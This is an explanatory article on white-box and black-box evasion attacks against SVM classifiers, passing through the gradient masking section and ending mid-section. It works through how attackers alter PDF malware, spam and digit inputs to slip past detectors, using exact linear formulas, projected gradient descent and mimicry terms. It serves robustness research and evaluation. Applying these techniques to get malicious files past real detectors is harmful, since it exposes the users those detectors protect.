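# White-box attacks on SVM classifiers and the gap between white-box and black-box robustness evaluations

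## What is a support vector machine, and what can an attacker know about it?

A support vector machine (SVM) is a machine-learning method for sorting inputs into two classes. From a set of labelled examples it learns a boundary, and each new input gets the label of the side on which it falls. Cortes and Vapnik (1995), in *Support-Vector Networks*, described the general form of the method, and security engineers later took it up for spam filters and malware detectors. In that line of work some of the people who produce the inputs want the classifier to be wrong about them. A malware author who rewrites a file until the detector passes it has carried out an evasion attack: a change to an input, at test time, that makes a trained classifier mislabel it. (Tampering with the training data is called poisoning and is a separate subject.)

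How well evasion works depends partly on what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses full knowledge of the trained model, while a black-box attack doesn't use the model's parameters. Researchers use both to measure a classifier's robustness, and the two can give quite different results for the same classifier.

SVMs are still common tools. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) lists them with logistic regression and convolutional neural networks as examples of the models behind most predictive AI, and the free Python library scikit-learn includes them. Much current robustness research concerns deep neural networks instead. For example, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) test deep image classifiers in *Adversarial Frontiers*.

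### The linear SVM

An SVM receives each input as a vector x, a list of numbers that describe its features. In the PDF malware detector that Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014), in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments*, attacked, each feature is the number of times a certain keyword occurs in the file, with about 100 keywords in all. The simplest SVM multiplies every feature by a weight, sums the results and adds a constant:

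g(x) = w·x + b

This is the decision function, and its value is the input's score. The classifier assigns an input to the positive class (here, malicious) if its score is zero or more, and to the negative class if its score is below zero. The points where g(x) = 0 form a hyperplane, a flat surface whose direction depends on w and whose position depends on b. An attacker with a malicious file wants to bring its score below zero.

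Many hyperplanes may separate the same training examples. An SVM uses the one farthest from its nearest example, and that distance is the margin. The distance from any point x to the hyperplane is |g(x)|/‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of the weight vector. Multiplying w and b by the same positive number does not move the boundary, so by convention they are scaled to give the nearest examples scores of +1 and −1. The margin is then 1/‖w‖, so a wider margin means a shorter weight vector.

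Real data seldom separate cleanly. The soft-margin SVM therefore lets some examples violate the margin, at a price. Training solves this problem:

minimize ½‖w‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ, subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here yᵢ is the label of training example xᵢ, either +1 or −1, and the slack ξᵢ measures how far that example falls short of its side of the margin. The designer chooses the regularization constant C, which sets how heavily slack is penalized. A large C makes the SVM fit the training examples more closely, even if that requires large weights, while a small C allows more violations in return for a wider margin. Because the weights determine how fast the score changes with each feature, C has some effect on evasion.

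### The kernel SVM

A flat boundary is too crude for many problems. The way round this comes from an equivalent form of the training problem (the dual), which assigns each training example a multiplier αᵢ between 0 and C. The weight vector is then a combination of training examples, w = Σ αᵢyᵢxᵢ, and the examples enter the score only through the products xᵢ·x. Replacing each product with a kernel function k gives

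g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢk(x, xᵢ) + b

A kernel is a measure of similarity that equals an inner product in another space, often one with far more dimensions. The SVM's boundary is flat in that space but can be curved in the original one. The SVM can use the kernel without computing coordinates in the other space.

Most multipliers are usually zero. An example beyond the margin has αᵢ = 0 and drops out of the sum, and the examples that remain are the support vectors. scikit-learn's *Support Vector Machines* uses the term for all training points that appear in the decision function, while Biggio and colleagues reserve it for points exactly on the margin (0 < αᵢ < C) and call points that violate the margin (αᵢ = C) error vectors.

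The kernel that matters most for evasion is the radial basis function, or RBF:

k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The similarity equals 1 when x and xᵢ coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant γ. At a squared distance of 10, γ = 0.1 gives a similarity of about 0.37, and γ = 1 gives about 0.00005. The score is like a landscape with a hill around each malicious support vector and a pit around each benign one, and a larger γ makes the hills and pits narrower. Far from all the support vectors, the sum approaches 0 and g(x) approaches b, so b determines the label there almost regardless of the input.

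A linear SVM reduces its training data to w and b, but an RBF SVM has to keep its support vectors, which are training examples, to compute a score.

### How much may the attacker change?

Evasion would be trivial without a limit on changes to the input, because an attacker could replace the malicious file with a harmless one. Evaluations therefore set a perturbation budget ε, the largest distance allowed between the original and altered inputs. Three common distances are ℓ1, the sum of the absolute changes to all features; ℓ2, the straight-line distance; and ℓ∞, the largest change to any single feature. If an attacker changes one feature by 3 and another by 4, the ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ distances are 7, 5 and 4.

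The same ε can allow very different changes under different distances. For a handwritten digit of 28 × 28 = 784 pixels, with brightness scaled from 0 to 1, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1 allows every pixel to change by 0.1. Changing them all by that much gives a distance of 2.8 in ℓ2 and 78.4 in ℓ1. In their digit experiment, Biggio and colleagues used an ℓ1 budget of about 19.6, enough to turn about 20 pixels from black to white or to shift every pixel by about 6 of its 255 grey levels.

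For malware, the distance should reflect how hard a change is for the attacker to make. With keyword counts, ℓ1 is the number of keywords added, so ε = 10 allows up to ten additions. Biggio and colleagues allowed only additions, since inserting an embedded object into a PDF is easy but removing one tends to corrupt the file. Such domain rules can matter as much as ε. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) concedes that mathematical budgets like these match real threats poorly, but defends them as a minimum standard because a classifier that fails within the budget will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, even though robustness within the budget does not carry over to them.

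### Measuring the damage

Robust accuracy at budget ε is the share of inputs that the classifier labels correctly, both unchanged and under every allowed change. As Carlini and colleagues point out, evaluators usually cannot compute this worst case exactly, so they run an attack and measure attacked accuracy, the share of inputs still labelled correctly. Attacked accuracy is never lower than robust accuracy on the same inputs and budget, because every error the attack finds also counts against robust accuracy, and the attack may miss others.

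Testing a classifier at a single budget measures its performance only at that budget, and the choice of budget can be arbitrary. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, recommend a security evaluation curve, which plots the classifier's performance against the budget. One way to build the curve is to find the smallest change to each input that causes a mistake. Scionis and colleagues define the curve's height at ε as the share of inputs for which this change is larger than ε. The curve starts at ordinary accuracy when ε = 0 and never rises as ε grows.

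Two such curves may cross, in which case which classifier is more robust depends on the budget. When Scionis and colleagues moved ε away from the reference value of a standard benchmark, 17 defended models on the CIFAR-10 image set shifted by at least five places in the ℓ2 ranking. However, according to *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective* (2020), 12 of 22 robustness papers at three leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 contained results for only one budget.

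Lowering the threshold on g(x) catches more malware but also flags more harmless files, and a detector that flagged everything would be impossible to evade but useless. Fixing the false-positive rate first avoids this problem. Biggio and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector wrongly flags 0.5% of benign files, then plot the share of malicious files it misses as the budget grows from 0 to 50 added keywords. This share, the evasion rate at a fixed false-positive rate, may start above zero because a detector misses some unaltered malware. The threshold is also hard to estimate precisely because their test sets held only 500 files. If about half were benign, 0.5% is little more than one file. They averaged over five random splits, which helps somewhat.

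### What the attacker may know

Biggio and Roli describe an attacker's knowledge with four items:

- the training data, for instance the PDF files from which the SVM learned;
- the features, such as the list of keywords it counts;
- the learning algorithm, for example an SVM with an RBF kernel;
- the trained parameters, meaning w and b for a linear SVM, or the multipliers, support vectors and b for a kernel SVM.

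Answers from the deployed classifier are a further source of information. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a paper first presented in 2013, count them as a fifth item. The usual attack settings then look like this:

| Setting | Training data | Features | Algorithm | Parameters | Target's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | Usually known | Known | Known | Known | Not needed |
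| Limited knowledge | Similar data | Known | Known | Unknown | Sometimes labels |
| Transfer without queries | Similar data | Known | Often unknown | Unknown | None |
| Score-based queries | Unknown | Partly known | Unknown | Unknown | g(x) or a probability |
| Decision-based queries | Unknown | Partly known | Unknown | Unknown | Labels only |

The first row needs a qualification, because definitions of the white-box attacker differ. Biggio and Roli give the attacker all four items, whereas the perfect-knowledge attacker in the 2014 SVM experiments knows g(x) but not the training set. For a linear SVM, the attacker doesn't need the training set, because w and b determine every score. For an RBF SVM, an attacker who knows the formula for g(x) also knows part of the training set, because the formula contains the support vectors, which are training points.

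The limited-knowledge attacker, also called gray-box, knows the features and the type of classifier but not the trained model, so the attacker trains a substitute, called a surrogate, on similar data. In the PDF experiments, Biggio and colleagues trained the surrogate on 100 files, a fifth as many as the target was trained on, and used the target's answers as labels. An attack computed on a surrogate and then used on the target is a transfer attack. Attackers with quite different amounts of knowledge can use this method.

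Query attacks use the target's outputs directly. An SVM's most informative output is g(x). Some systems return a probability, which an SVM does not produce on its own; scikit-learn obtains it through an additional five-fold cross-validation. A decision-based attacker sees only "malicious" or "benign" and has to locate the boundary by observing when the label changes.

### What "black-box" means in different papers

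*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) defines a black-box attacker as one who knows the features and has a similar dataset, but doesn't know the type of classifier and can't query it. In *Blocking Transferability of Adversarial Examples in Black-Box Learning Systems* (2017), the black-box attacker also has similar data but can query the target for the label of any input. That paper calls an attacker without query access "blind", which roughly matches the black-box attacker in the 2018 paper.

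Usage varies even within one research group. *Wild Patterns*, by Biggio and Roli, describes an attacker who knows the features and has substitutes for the other three items, and calls this case gray-box. The paper by Demontis and colleagues, who include Biggio and Roli, calls the same case black-box.

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), written for NIST, gives the current official definitions. A white-box attacker has full knowledge of the system, including the training data. A black-box attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it. Gray-box covers everything in between, and a gray-box attacker is commonly assumed to know the feature representation and have data distributed like the training data. By these definitions, the attackers in Demontis and colleagues' work are gray-box. Researchers comparing older results therefore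 have to check each threat model rather than rely on its label.

An attacker rarely knows nothing about a classifier. Biggio and Roli note that an attacker always knows what the classifier is for, and so roughly what data it was trained on, and must have some idea of which changes to an input can affect its features. For example, if a malware detector analyzes a program's behavior as it runs, inserting code that never executes will have no effect.

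Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) use a finer scheme in *SoK*. They sort 164 black-box attacks by whether the attacker may send queries, how detailed the answers are, how much data the attacker starts with, and how closely that data resembles the target's. The attacks they surveyed target image classifiers, so some of the scheme's distinctions are unnecessary for SVMs. For example, it has a separate category for answers that show only the few most likely classes, but a two-class SVM doesn't need one because the probability of one class determines the probability of the other.

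These distinctions affect the white-box/black-box gap, which is the difference in attacked accuracy (or evasion rate) between white-box and black-box attacks on the same model, with the same inputs and budget. A black-box attacker who has trained a surrogate on labels returned by the target may come close to the white-box result. A gap measured with that attacker may not apply to one who has never seen the target's outputs and so starts with much less information.

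## How does an attacker who knows the full model evade an SVM?

For a linear SVM, an attacker who knows w and b can calculate the smallest evading change with a formula. A kernel SVM has a curved boundary and no such formula, so the attacker searches for a small evading change step by step, guided by the slope of the score.

### The exact attack on a linear SVM

Suppose a malicious input x has a positive score g(x) = w·x + b, and the attacker adds a change δ. The score becomes g(x) + w·δ, so the input reaches the boundary when w·δ = −g(x). How far a change of a given size can lower the score depends on the dual norm ‖w‖*, which *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines as the largest value of |w·δ| over all changes δ of size at most 1. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and ℓ1 and ℓ∞ are duals of each other.

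A change of size s therefore lowers the score by at most s‖w‖*, and the smallest change that reaches the boundary has size

g(x)/‖w‖*

*Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) proves a lower bound on the size of the change needed to evade any smooth classifier and shows that the bound is exact for linear classifiers. Since a score of exactly zero still counts as malicious, the attacker has to change the input by slightly more than this bound.

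Take w = (3, 4), b = −5 and x = (3, 1). The score is 9 + 4 − 5 = 8, and the smallest changes are:

| Distance | Dual norm of w | Size of change | Change | New input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | √(3² + 4²) = 5 | 8/5 = 1.6 | (−0.96, −1.28) | (2.04, −0.28) |
| ℓ∞ | 3 + 4 = 7 | 8/7 ≈ 1.14 | (−1.14, −1.14) | (1.86, −0.14) |
| ℓ1 | max(3, 4) = 4 | 8/4 = 2 | (0, −2) | (3, −1) |

All three new inputs have a score of zero, up to rounding. Under ℓ2 each feature moves in proportion to its weight, under ℓ∞ every feature moves by the same amount, and under ℓ1 the whole change goes into the feature with the largest weight. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* (2022) gives the best change for every ℓp distance with p ≥ 1, using a 1997 result by Melachrinoudis. In *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017), Demontis, Russu and colleagues describe the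 ℓ2 attack on images as a slight blur and the ℓ1 attack as salt-and-pepper noise.

The formula also shows that a linear SVM can be hard to evade under one distance and easy under another. The weights (3, 4) and (5, 0) have the same ℓ2 length. If an input scores 8 under both, an ℓ1 attacker needs a change of 2 against the first and 1.6 against the second, while an ℓ∞ attacker needs 1.14 against the first and 1.6 against the second. Evenly spread weights therefore help against ℓ1 attackers, who want to alter few features. Demontis, Russu and colleagues confirmed this on spam and PDF malware, where an SVM trained to keep its largest weight small withstood ℓ1 attacks better than a standard one.

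### When features have limits

The formula assumes that every feature can take any value, but keyword counts can't be negative, and all three new inputs in the table have a negative second feature. Setting the negative values to zero afterwards doesn't work. The ℓ2 solution (2.04, −0.28) becomes (2.04, 0), which scores 1.12 and is still classified as malicious.

An exact solution has to take account of the limits from the start. Hein and Andriushchenko give algorithms that do this for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞, and their running time is little more than that of sorting the features. The ℓ1 version is greedy:

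1. Sort the features by the absolute size of their weights.
2. Push the feature with the largest weight in the direction that lowers the score, as far as its limit allows.
3. Continue with the next feature until the score reaches zero, and move the last feature only as far as necessary.

In the example, the second feature falls from 1 to 0, which lowers the score by 4. The score must fall by another 4, and each unit decrease in the first feature lowers it by 3, so the first feature falls by 4/3. The new input is (5/3, 0), and the ℓ1 distance rises from 2 to 7/3. Here the same point also happens to be the best choice for ℓ2 and ℓ∞, at distances of 5/3 and 4/3.

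Limits on feature values can also make evasion impossible. An attacker can check this by setting every feature with a positive weight to its lowest allowed value and every feature with a negative weight to its highest. If the score is still zero or more with these values, no budget is large enough. In the example, an attacker who can only add keywords cannot evade the detector, because both weights are positive and every addition raises the score. If the detector also counted a third keyword with weight −2, four copies would bring the score to zero and a fifth would evade detection.

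Attacks of this kind on linear filters are older than the current research on adversarial examples. Biggio and Roli trace them to work on spam between 2004 and 2006, in which researchers altered the words with the largest absolute weights first. Biggio and colleagues' attack on linear SVMs in their PDF experiment followed the same pattern. It added one keyword, usually /Linearized, until its count reached the maximum of 100, then moved on to the next.

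For features that are whole-number counts or are either present or absent, the greedy choice is still exact as long as every change takes the same effort and can be made separately. *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) examines this condition for a linear SVM that detects Android malware from features such as permissions and calls to system functions. Adding a feature is usually safe, since an attacker can put it in code that never runs. Removing one is harder, because hiding a suspicious call means encrypting it, and the extra code may introduce new suspicious calls. An attack computed on the feature vector alone may therefore underestimate the work involved.

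### Following the slope of a kernel SVM

Biggio and Roli point out that an attacker doesn't need to invert the kernel's transformation to evade a nonlinear SVM. The gradient of g, which holds the slope of the score along each feature, shows which features to change and in which direction. By 2013 many researchers thought that nonlinear classifiers might resist evasion better. Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov reported that their most aggressive attack on an RBF SVM for PDF malware succeeded for only 0.025% of malicious files, and they suggested that the transformation was hard to invert. They were also in the group, with Biggio, that built a 2013 attack using the gradient.

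In its basic form, the attack tries to solve this problem:

minimize g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ ε

Here x⁰ is the original malicious input and d is the chosen distance. The attacker can add further constraints, such as keeping pixel values between 0 and 1, or requiring x ≥ x⁰ if features can only increase.

Differentiating the kernel SVM's score term by term gives

∇g(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ∇k(x, xᵢ)

so the attacker only needs the gradient of the kernel. For a linear kernel this is xᵢ, and the sum is w at every point. For the RBF kernel and the polynomial kernel, k(x, xᵢ) = (x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ, the gradients are

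RBF: ∇k(x, xᵢ) = −2γ exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)(x − xᵢ)

polynomial: ∇k(x, xᵢ) = p(x·xᵢ + c)ᵖ⁻¹xᵢ

To lower the score, the attacker moves against the gradient. With an RBF kernel, each malicious support vector then pushes the input directly away from itself, and each benign one pulls it closer. The strength of this push or pull depends on the distance r through r·exp(−γr²), which peaks at r = 1/√(2γ), or about 2.2 for γ = 0.1 and 0.7 for γ = 1. With a large γ, only nearby support vectors therefore have much effect. With a polynomial kernel, each support vector instead contributes a push along xᵢ itself, regardless of where x is relative to it. For example, with p = 2, c = 1, xᵢ = (1, 2) and x = (3, 1), the product x·xᵢ is 5 and the kernel's gradient is 2·6·(1, 2) = (12, 24).

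### The algorithm, line by line

Biggio and colleagues solve the problem by projected gradient descent, which alternates between a step downhill and a correction that keeps the input within the budget:

1. Start at the original input x⁰ and choose a step size t.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and scale it to length 1. Each step then has length t, however steep or flat the score is.
3. Subtract t times this vector from the current point.
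4. If the new point is farther than ε from x⁰, project it back to the edge of the allowed region.
5. Repeat from line 2 until a step no longer lowers the score by more than a small constant, and return the last point.

The projection depends on how distance is measured. Under ℓ2, the attacker shrinks the whole change until its length is ε. Under ℓ∞, the attacker trims each feature's change to at most ε. If the features also have limits, the attacker can then clip each one to its allowed range. The result stays within the budget because x⁰ is inside the limits, so clipping only moves features closer to their original values.

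Suppose the attack runs on the linear example with ε = 2 in ℓ2, t = 0.5 and no limits on the features. The gradient is always (3, 4), or (0.6, 0.8) when normalized to length 1, so the first step moves the input from (3, 1) to (2.7, 0.6) and lowers the score from 8 to 5.5. After four steps, the input is (1.8, −0.6), its score is −2 and its distance from the start is exactly 2. A fifth step would exceed the budget, so the projection returns the input to the same point and the algorithm stops.

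The original stopping rule needs a correction. Biggio and colleagues printed it in 2013, and again in their 2014 chapter on SVMs, as F(xᵐ) − F(xᵐ⁻¹) < a small constant, where F is the quantity to minimize and m counts the steps. Any step that reduces F makes this difference negative, so a program that followed the rule literally would stop after one step. Demontis and colleagues use the absolute difference instead in their study of transfer attacks.

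They also replace the fixed step with a line search, which tries several step lengths along the gradient and keeps a good one. Their attack usually converged after about a hundred iterations. *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning models*, a tutorial for the Python library SecML, compares the two versions on an RBF SVM with γ = 100 and two features. Both evaded the SVM from the same starting point within an ℓ2 distance of 0.4, but the line search needed 6 gradient evaluations and the fixed step needed 39. The comparison covers only one input, and the counts leave out the extra score evaluations that a line search requires.

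For a linear SVM, every step goes in the best ℓ2 direction and the search ends at the true minimum. Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) note in *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* that the attacker's problem is in general non-convex unless the model is linear in its input, so a search against a kernel SVM can end at a local minimum far above the lowest reachable score. They still attack kernel machines, including SVMs, with projected gradient descent. They run both the ordinary version and AutoPGD, which adapts its step size, and report whichever result is worse for the classifier.

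### The mimicry term

A descent can also head in a hopeless direction from the start. Consider an SVM trained on three points on a line: a benign one at 0 and malicious ones at −2 and 2. With an RBF kernel, γ = 1 and no margin violations allowed, its score is

g(x) = 0.683·[exp(−(x − 2)²) + exp(−(x + 2)²) − 2exp(−x²)] + 0.342

The benign region lies between about −0.94 and 0.94, and everything outside it is malicious. An attacker who starts at x⁰ = 3 with a budget of 2.5 could reach the benign region. But the malicious support vector at 2 makes the slope at 3 negative, so the descent moves right, away from that region, and the score falls from 0.59 towards 0.34 without reaching zero.

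Biggio and colleagues deal with this by adding a reward for resembling legitimate samples. The attacker now minimizes

F(x) = g(x) − (λ/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ ε

where the sum runs over n samples that the classifier labels benign. Apart from a constant factor, the average (1/n) Σ exp(−d(x, xᵢ)/h) is a kernel density estimate, a measure of how many benign samples lie near x. The bandwidth h sets how far each sample's influence reaches, and λ sets how much the density counts relative to the score. They call this the mimicry term, after attacks on network intrusion detectors in which malicious traffic imitates normal traffic.

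In the example, let λ = 5 and h = 3, and use the one benign training point. At x = 3, the score pushes the input right with a slope of 0.50, while the mimicry term pushes it left with a slope of 0.61. The descent therefore moves left over the hill at 2 and stops at the edge of the budget, x = 0.5, where g is about −0.65. With λ = 4, the mimicry term would have been too weak, and the input would still have moved right.

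The attacker thus has to match λ to the scale of the score. The gradient of the mimicry term is proportional to λ/(nh), and Biggio and colleagues advise making this ratio at least comparable to the range of g. In the PDF experiment they used h = 10, at most the 50 nearest benign samples and λ = 500, which gives a ratio of 1 when n = 50. With ℓ1 as the distance, each benign sample contributes the sign of x − xᵢ for each feature to the gradient. (Both papers have x − xᵢ itself in that formula, which is a slip.)

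On a linear boundary, the mimicry term only makes the attack less efficient. The direction −w lowers the score fastest for a given ℓ2 change, and the term pulls the path away from it towards benign samples. If the path makes an angle θ with −w, the attacker needs 1/cos θ times as much change for the same drop in score, which is twice as much at 60 degrees. On a curved boundary, the term can let the attack succeed where plain descent fails. In the PDF experiment, mimicry hindered attacks on linear SVMs but helped against an RBF SVM with γ = 1. Mimicry can also fail on a curved boundary. If the SVM labels some empty region benign, plain descent may reach it with a small change, while the mimicry term pulls the input towards real benign samples that may lie beyond the budget.

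Biggio and colleagues illustrate the effect with handwritten digits. They trained a linear SVM with C = 1 on 100 images to distinguish "3" from "7", treated "3" as the malicious class, and altered one correctly classified "3". They changed the image by a total of 10 grey levels per step, reaching the budget of 5,000 after 500 steps. Without mimicry, the score dropped quickly and the SVM labelled the image "7", though it only faintly resembled one. With mimicry (λ = 10), the score fell more slowly and the final image looked like a mixture of "3" and "7". An attacker who knew this classifier would have had no reason to use mimicry, because it was linear and easy to evade. A single image also can't show how often either version succeeds.

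### Whole-number features and fresh starts

A gradient step might call for 0.37 of a keyword. One remedy is to try every allowed change to a single feature and keep the one that lowers F most, but with many features this takes a large number of evaluations. Biggio and colleagues use the gradient to choose instead: the attacker changes the feature with the steepest slope, in the downhill direction, provided that the result is a valid input. (The update formula in their 2014 chapter lacks the minus sign that would make it go downhill.)

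Changing a feature by a whole unit can overshoot. With an RBF kernel and γ = 1, adding one keyword to an input that coincides with a support vector cuts their similarity from 1 to 0.37, and the slope at the starting point does not predict a drop that large. The attacker therefore has to compute F after each proposed change and reject any change that raises it.

The attack's result also depends on where it starts. For nonlinear classifiers, Demontis and colleagues run the attack twice, once from the original input and once from a random sample of the opposite class, projected onto the allowed region around the original. In the three-point example, the only benign sample is at 0 and its projection is 0.5, so the second run starts inside the benign region and needs no mimicry term. The attacker keeps the better result, so the extra run takes more computing time but cannot weaken the attack.

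### Smallest change or lowest score?

The gradient attack is a maximum-confidence attack, which uses its whole budget to push the score as low as possible. A minimum-distance attack instead finds the smallest change that alters the label. In the linear example under ℓ2, the minimum-distance attack changes the input by 1.6 and brings the score to about 0. With a budget of 2, the maximum-confidence attack lowers the score to 8 − 2·5 = −2.

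Biggio and colleagues prefer maximum confidence because a defender can easily stop an input that has only just crossed the boundary. If the detector in the example started flagging every input with a score of −1 or more, it would catch the first altered input and miss the second. Biggio and Roli consider it a misconception that adversarial examples should be minimally perturbed. They think small changes are useful for studying a classifier's sensitivity, but a security test should assume that attackers will use whatever freedom they have. High-confidence inputs are also more likely to work on a different model, which matters to attackers who must use a surrogate.

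Minimum-distance attacks on a kernel SVM reuse the linear formula. *DeepFool* (2015) replaces the score with its tangent at the current point, moves to where the tangent reaches zero, and repeats until the label changes. In the three-point example, an attacker at x = 1.5 has a score of 0.73 and a slope of 0.96. The first step is 0.73/0.96 ≈ 0.76 long and ends at x = 0.74, inside the benign region. The boundary was 0.56 away, so the step evades the classifier but overestimates the distance to the boundary.

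The attack in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (Croce and Hein, 2019) reduces this kind of error. Each step projects onto the plane where the classifier's linear approximation is zero, while keeping features within their limits and pulling the step towards the original input. After every success, the attack moves back towards the original. It has no gradient step size to tune, and multiplying the classifier's scores by a positive constant doesn't change the result.

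Exact minimum-distance and maximum-confidence attacks would agree on which inputs the attacker can get past the classifier at each budget ε, because an input's smallest evading change fits within ε exactly when the lowest score within ε is below zero. In practice, one minimum-distance run covers every budget, as Croce and Hein note, while a maximum-confidence attack needs a new run for each. Yadav and colleagues estimate the minimum distance by running a fixed-budget attack repeatedly and using bisection to find the smallest budget that works. The result is an upper bound on the true distance, since the attack may miss a smaller change.

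### Which steps need the trained parameters?

The attacker uses the trained parameters to compute g and its gradient. The constant b disappears from the gradient and from any comparison between two scores, so an attacker making a change of a fixed size can choose it without knowing b. Calculating the smallest evading change requires b, because b determines where the boundary lies. An attacker without b could submit an altered input to the classifier to see whether it works.

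The remaining steps don't require the trained model. The budget, the projection and the feature limits depend on the original input and on which changes are practical. The mimicry term and the restart from the opposite class require benign samples, which an attacker can often collect independently. The attacker may not know which samples the target classifies as benign, but if the classifier is accurate, the true labels are a good substitute.

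*Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* describes an attack that uses only such data. For each feature, the attacker subtracts the share of benign apps that have it from the share of malicious apps that do. These differences replace the SVM's weights, so the attacker first adds features common in benign apps and removes those common in malware. The estimate treats each feature separately, but SVM training sets all the weights together and may give quite different weights to two features that usually occur together. An attacker who also knows the learning algorithm can get a better estimate by training a surrogate SVM.

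## When does a white-box attack miss weaknesses that are there?

Even with full knowledge of a kernel SVM, an attacker's search can move in the wrong direction or stop too early. Accuracy under attack then stays high and the SVM looks robust, although an evading input may lie well within the budget. This failure is called gradient masking when misleading or vanishing gradients cause it. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) defines a related quantity, obscurity, as the true worst-case loss minus the loss that a particular attack achieves. The true worst case is easy to calculate in a small enough example.

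### How a narrow kernel misleads descent

Take an RBF SVM with one feature and two support vectors, a malicious one at 0 and a benign one at 1. With multipliers of 1 and b = 0, its score is

g(x) = exp(−γx²) − exp(−γ(x − 1)²)

The two terms are equal at x = 0.5, so the boundary lies there for every γ, and everything to its left is malicious. An attacker who starts at −0.1 therefore always needs a change of just over 0.6. The slope that guides the attacker is

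g′(x) = −2γx·exp(−γx²) + 2γ(x − 1)·exp(−γ(x − 1)²)

The first term comes from the malicious support vector and the second from the benign one. At x = −0.1 and γ = 1, they are 0.20 and −0.66, so the slope is about −0.46 and the score falls as x increases. It keeps falling until x = 0.5, where descent crosses the boundary.

With γ = 100, the first term is 7.4 and the second is negligible, so the slope is about +7.4. Descent therefore moves left, away from both the malicious support vector and the boundary. The score shrinks towards zero in that direction but never reaches it, and the attacker never turns back. The attack's failure makes the SVM look secure, although it is as easy to evade as before.

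Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, work out where the slope changes sign. For a malicious support vector at distance d₁ from the input and a benign one farther away on the same side, at distance d₂, this happens at

γ = ln(α₂d₂/α₁d₁)/(d₂² − d₁²)

where α₁ and α₂ are the multipliers. In the example, that is ln(11)/1.2, or about 2.0. Any larger γ sends the attacker left.

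A narrow kernel can also stall a search that starts in the right direction. From x = 0.1 with γ = 100, descent moves right, but by x = 0.4 the score is only about 0.0000001 and the slope about −0.00001. If each step is proportional to the slope, the search barely moves. Scaling the gradient to length 1 prevents that, but the search may still stop early, because a step from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers the score so little that it can trigger the stopping rule before the search has converged. Biggio and colleagues found similar flat regions in 2013 in neural networks trained to detect PDF malware. Plain descent could not start from many malicious files, and the mimicry term was critical for escaping the flat regions.

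### How often descent failed

Han and Rubinstein measured the effect on three datasets. MNIST and USPS contain images of handwritten digits, with 784 pixels per image in MNIST and 256 in USPS. Spambase contains 4,601 emails described by 57 features. For the two-class MNIST tests, they took the images of two digits from the first 10,000 training images.

Their attack was plain descent without a mimicry term, and it could change any feature. They scaled the first step so that the most-changed pixel moved by 5 to 10 grey levels, and let later steps grow with the square root of the step number, so the steps didn't shrink where the SVM's score was flat. They counted an attack as successful if the SVM's label changed within 30 steps, because they judged that longer attacks would leave obvious traces. This limit was generous, because an attack that kept pushing the same pixel could move it by at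 least 560 grey levels, more than twice the full range.

For the digits 3 and 4, the results were as follows:

| γ | Accuracy without attack | 3 → 4 success | 4 → 3 success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.025 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
| 0.035 | 99.6% | 76.0% | 98.1% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 0.125 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

(C was 10,000 in every row except the last, where it was 10, but Han and Rubinstein found that C had much less effect than γ.)

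A designer who looked only at this table would choose γ = 0.5, which appears to make the classifier much more secure without reducing its accuracy. Descent always succeeded against linear SVMs on the same data.

The attack's success rate can fall steeply as γ increases. For turning a 1 into a 2, it dropped from 90.1% at γ = 0.1 to 36.3% at γ = 0.125. On USPS, the success rate for turning a 0 into a 1 fell from 100% at γ = 0.001 to 4.7% at γ = 0.03. Han and Rubinstein describe a phase transition in all cases, but that seems too strong for Spambase, where the success rate for disguising spam declined gradually from 41.8% at γ = 0.2 to 13.3% at γ = 100.

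Much of the apparent benefit also disappears under a tighter budget. With the total change limited to 39.2 in ℓ1 and the change to any pixel limited to 0.3, attacks meant to turn a 3 into a 4 succeeded 34.5% of the time at γ = 0.01 and 12.5% at γ = 0.125. The gap between the two SVMs shrank from 85 points to 22 because most attacks on the smoother one (γ = 0.01) now failed too.

To predict which SVMs will resist, Han and Rubinstein propose measuring the share of support vectors that have one of the opposite class within a distance of 2/√γ. For the digit 3, this share fell along with the attack's success, from 100% at γ = 0.01 to 61.7% at γ = 0.05 and 0.1% at γ = 0.5. They conclude that wide separation between the two classes' support vectors makes a model more secure. The one-dimensional example suggests that the measure predicts whether descent will work, but not how far away the nearest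 evading input is. The support vectors in that example are 1 apart, and 2/√γ is 2 for γ = 1 but only 0.2 for γ = 100. By this measure only the second SVM is secure, although both have the boundary in the same place.

### A better attack on the same SVMs

The same paper contains evidence for that reading. In a ten-class task, Han and Rubinstein's SVM computes one score per digit and picks the digit with the highest score. Plain descent lowers the top score f₁. With a narrow kernel, it may also lower the runner-up's score f₂, so an image of a 3 scores lower as a 3 without scoring higher as any other digit.

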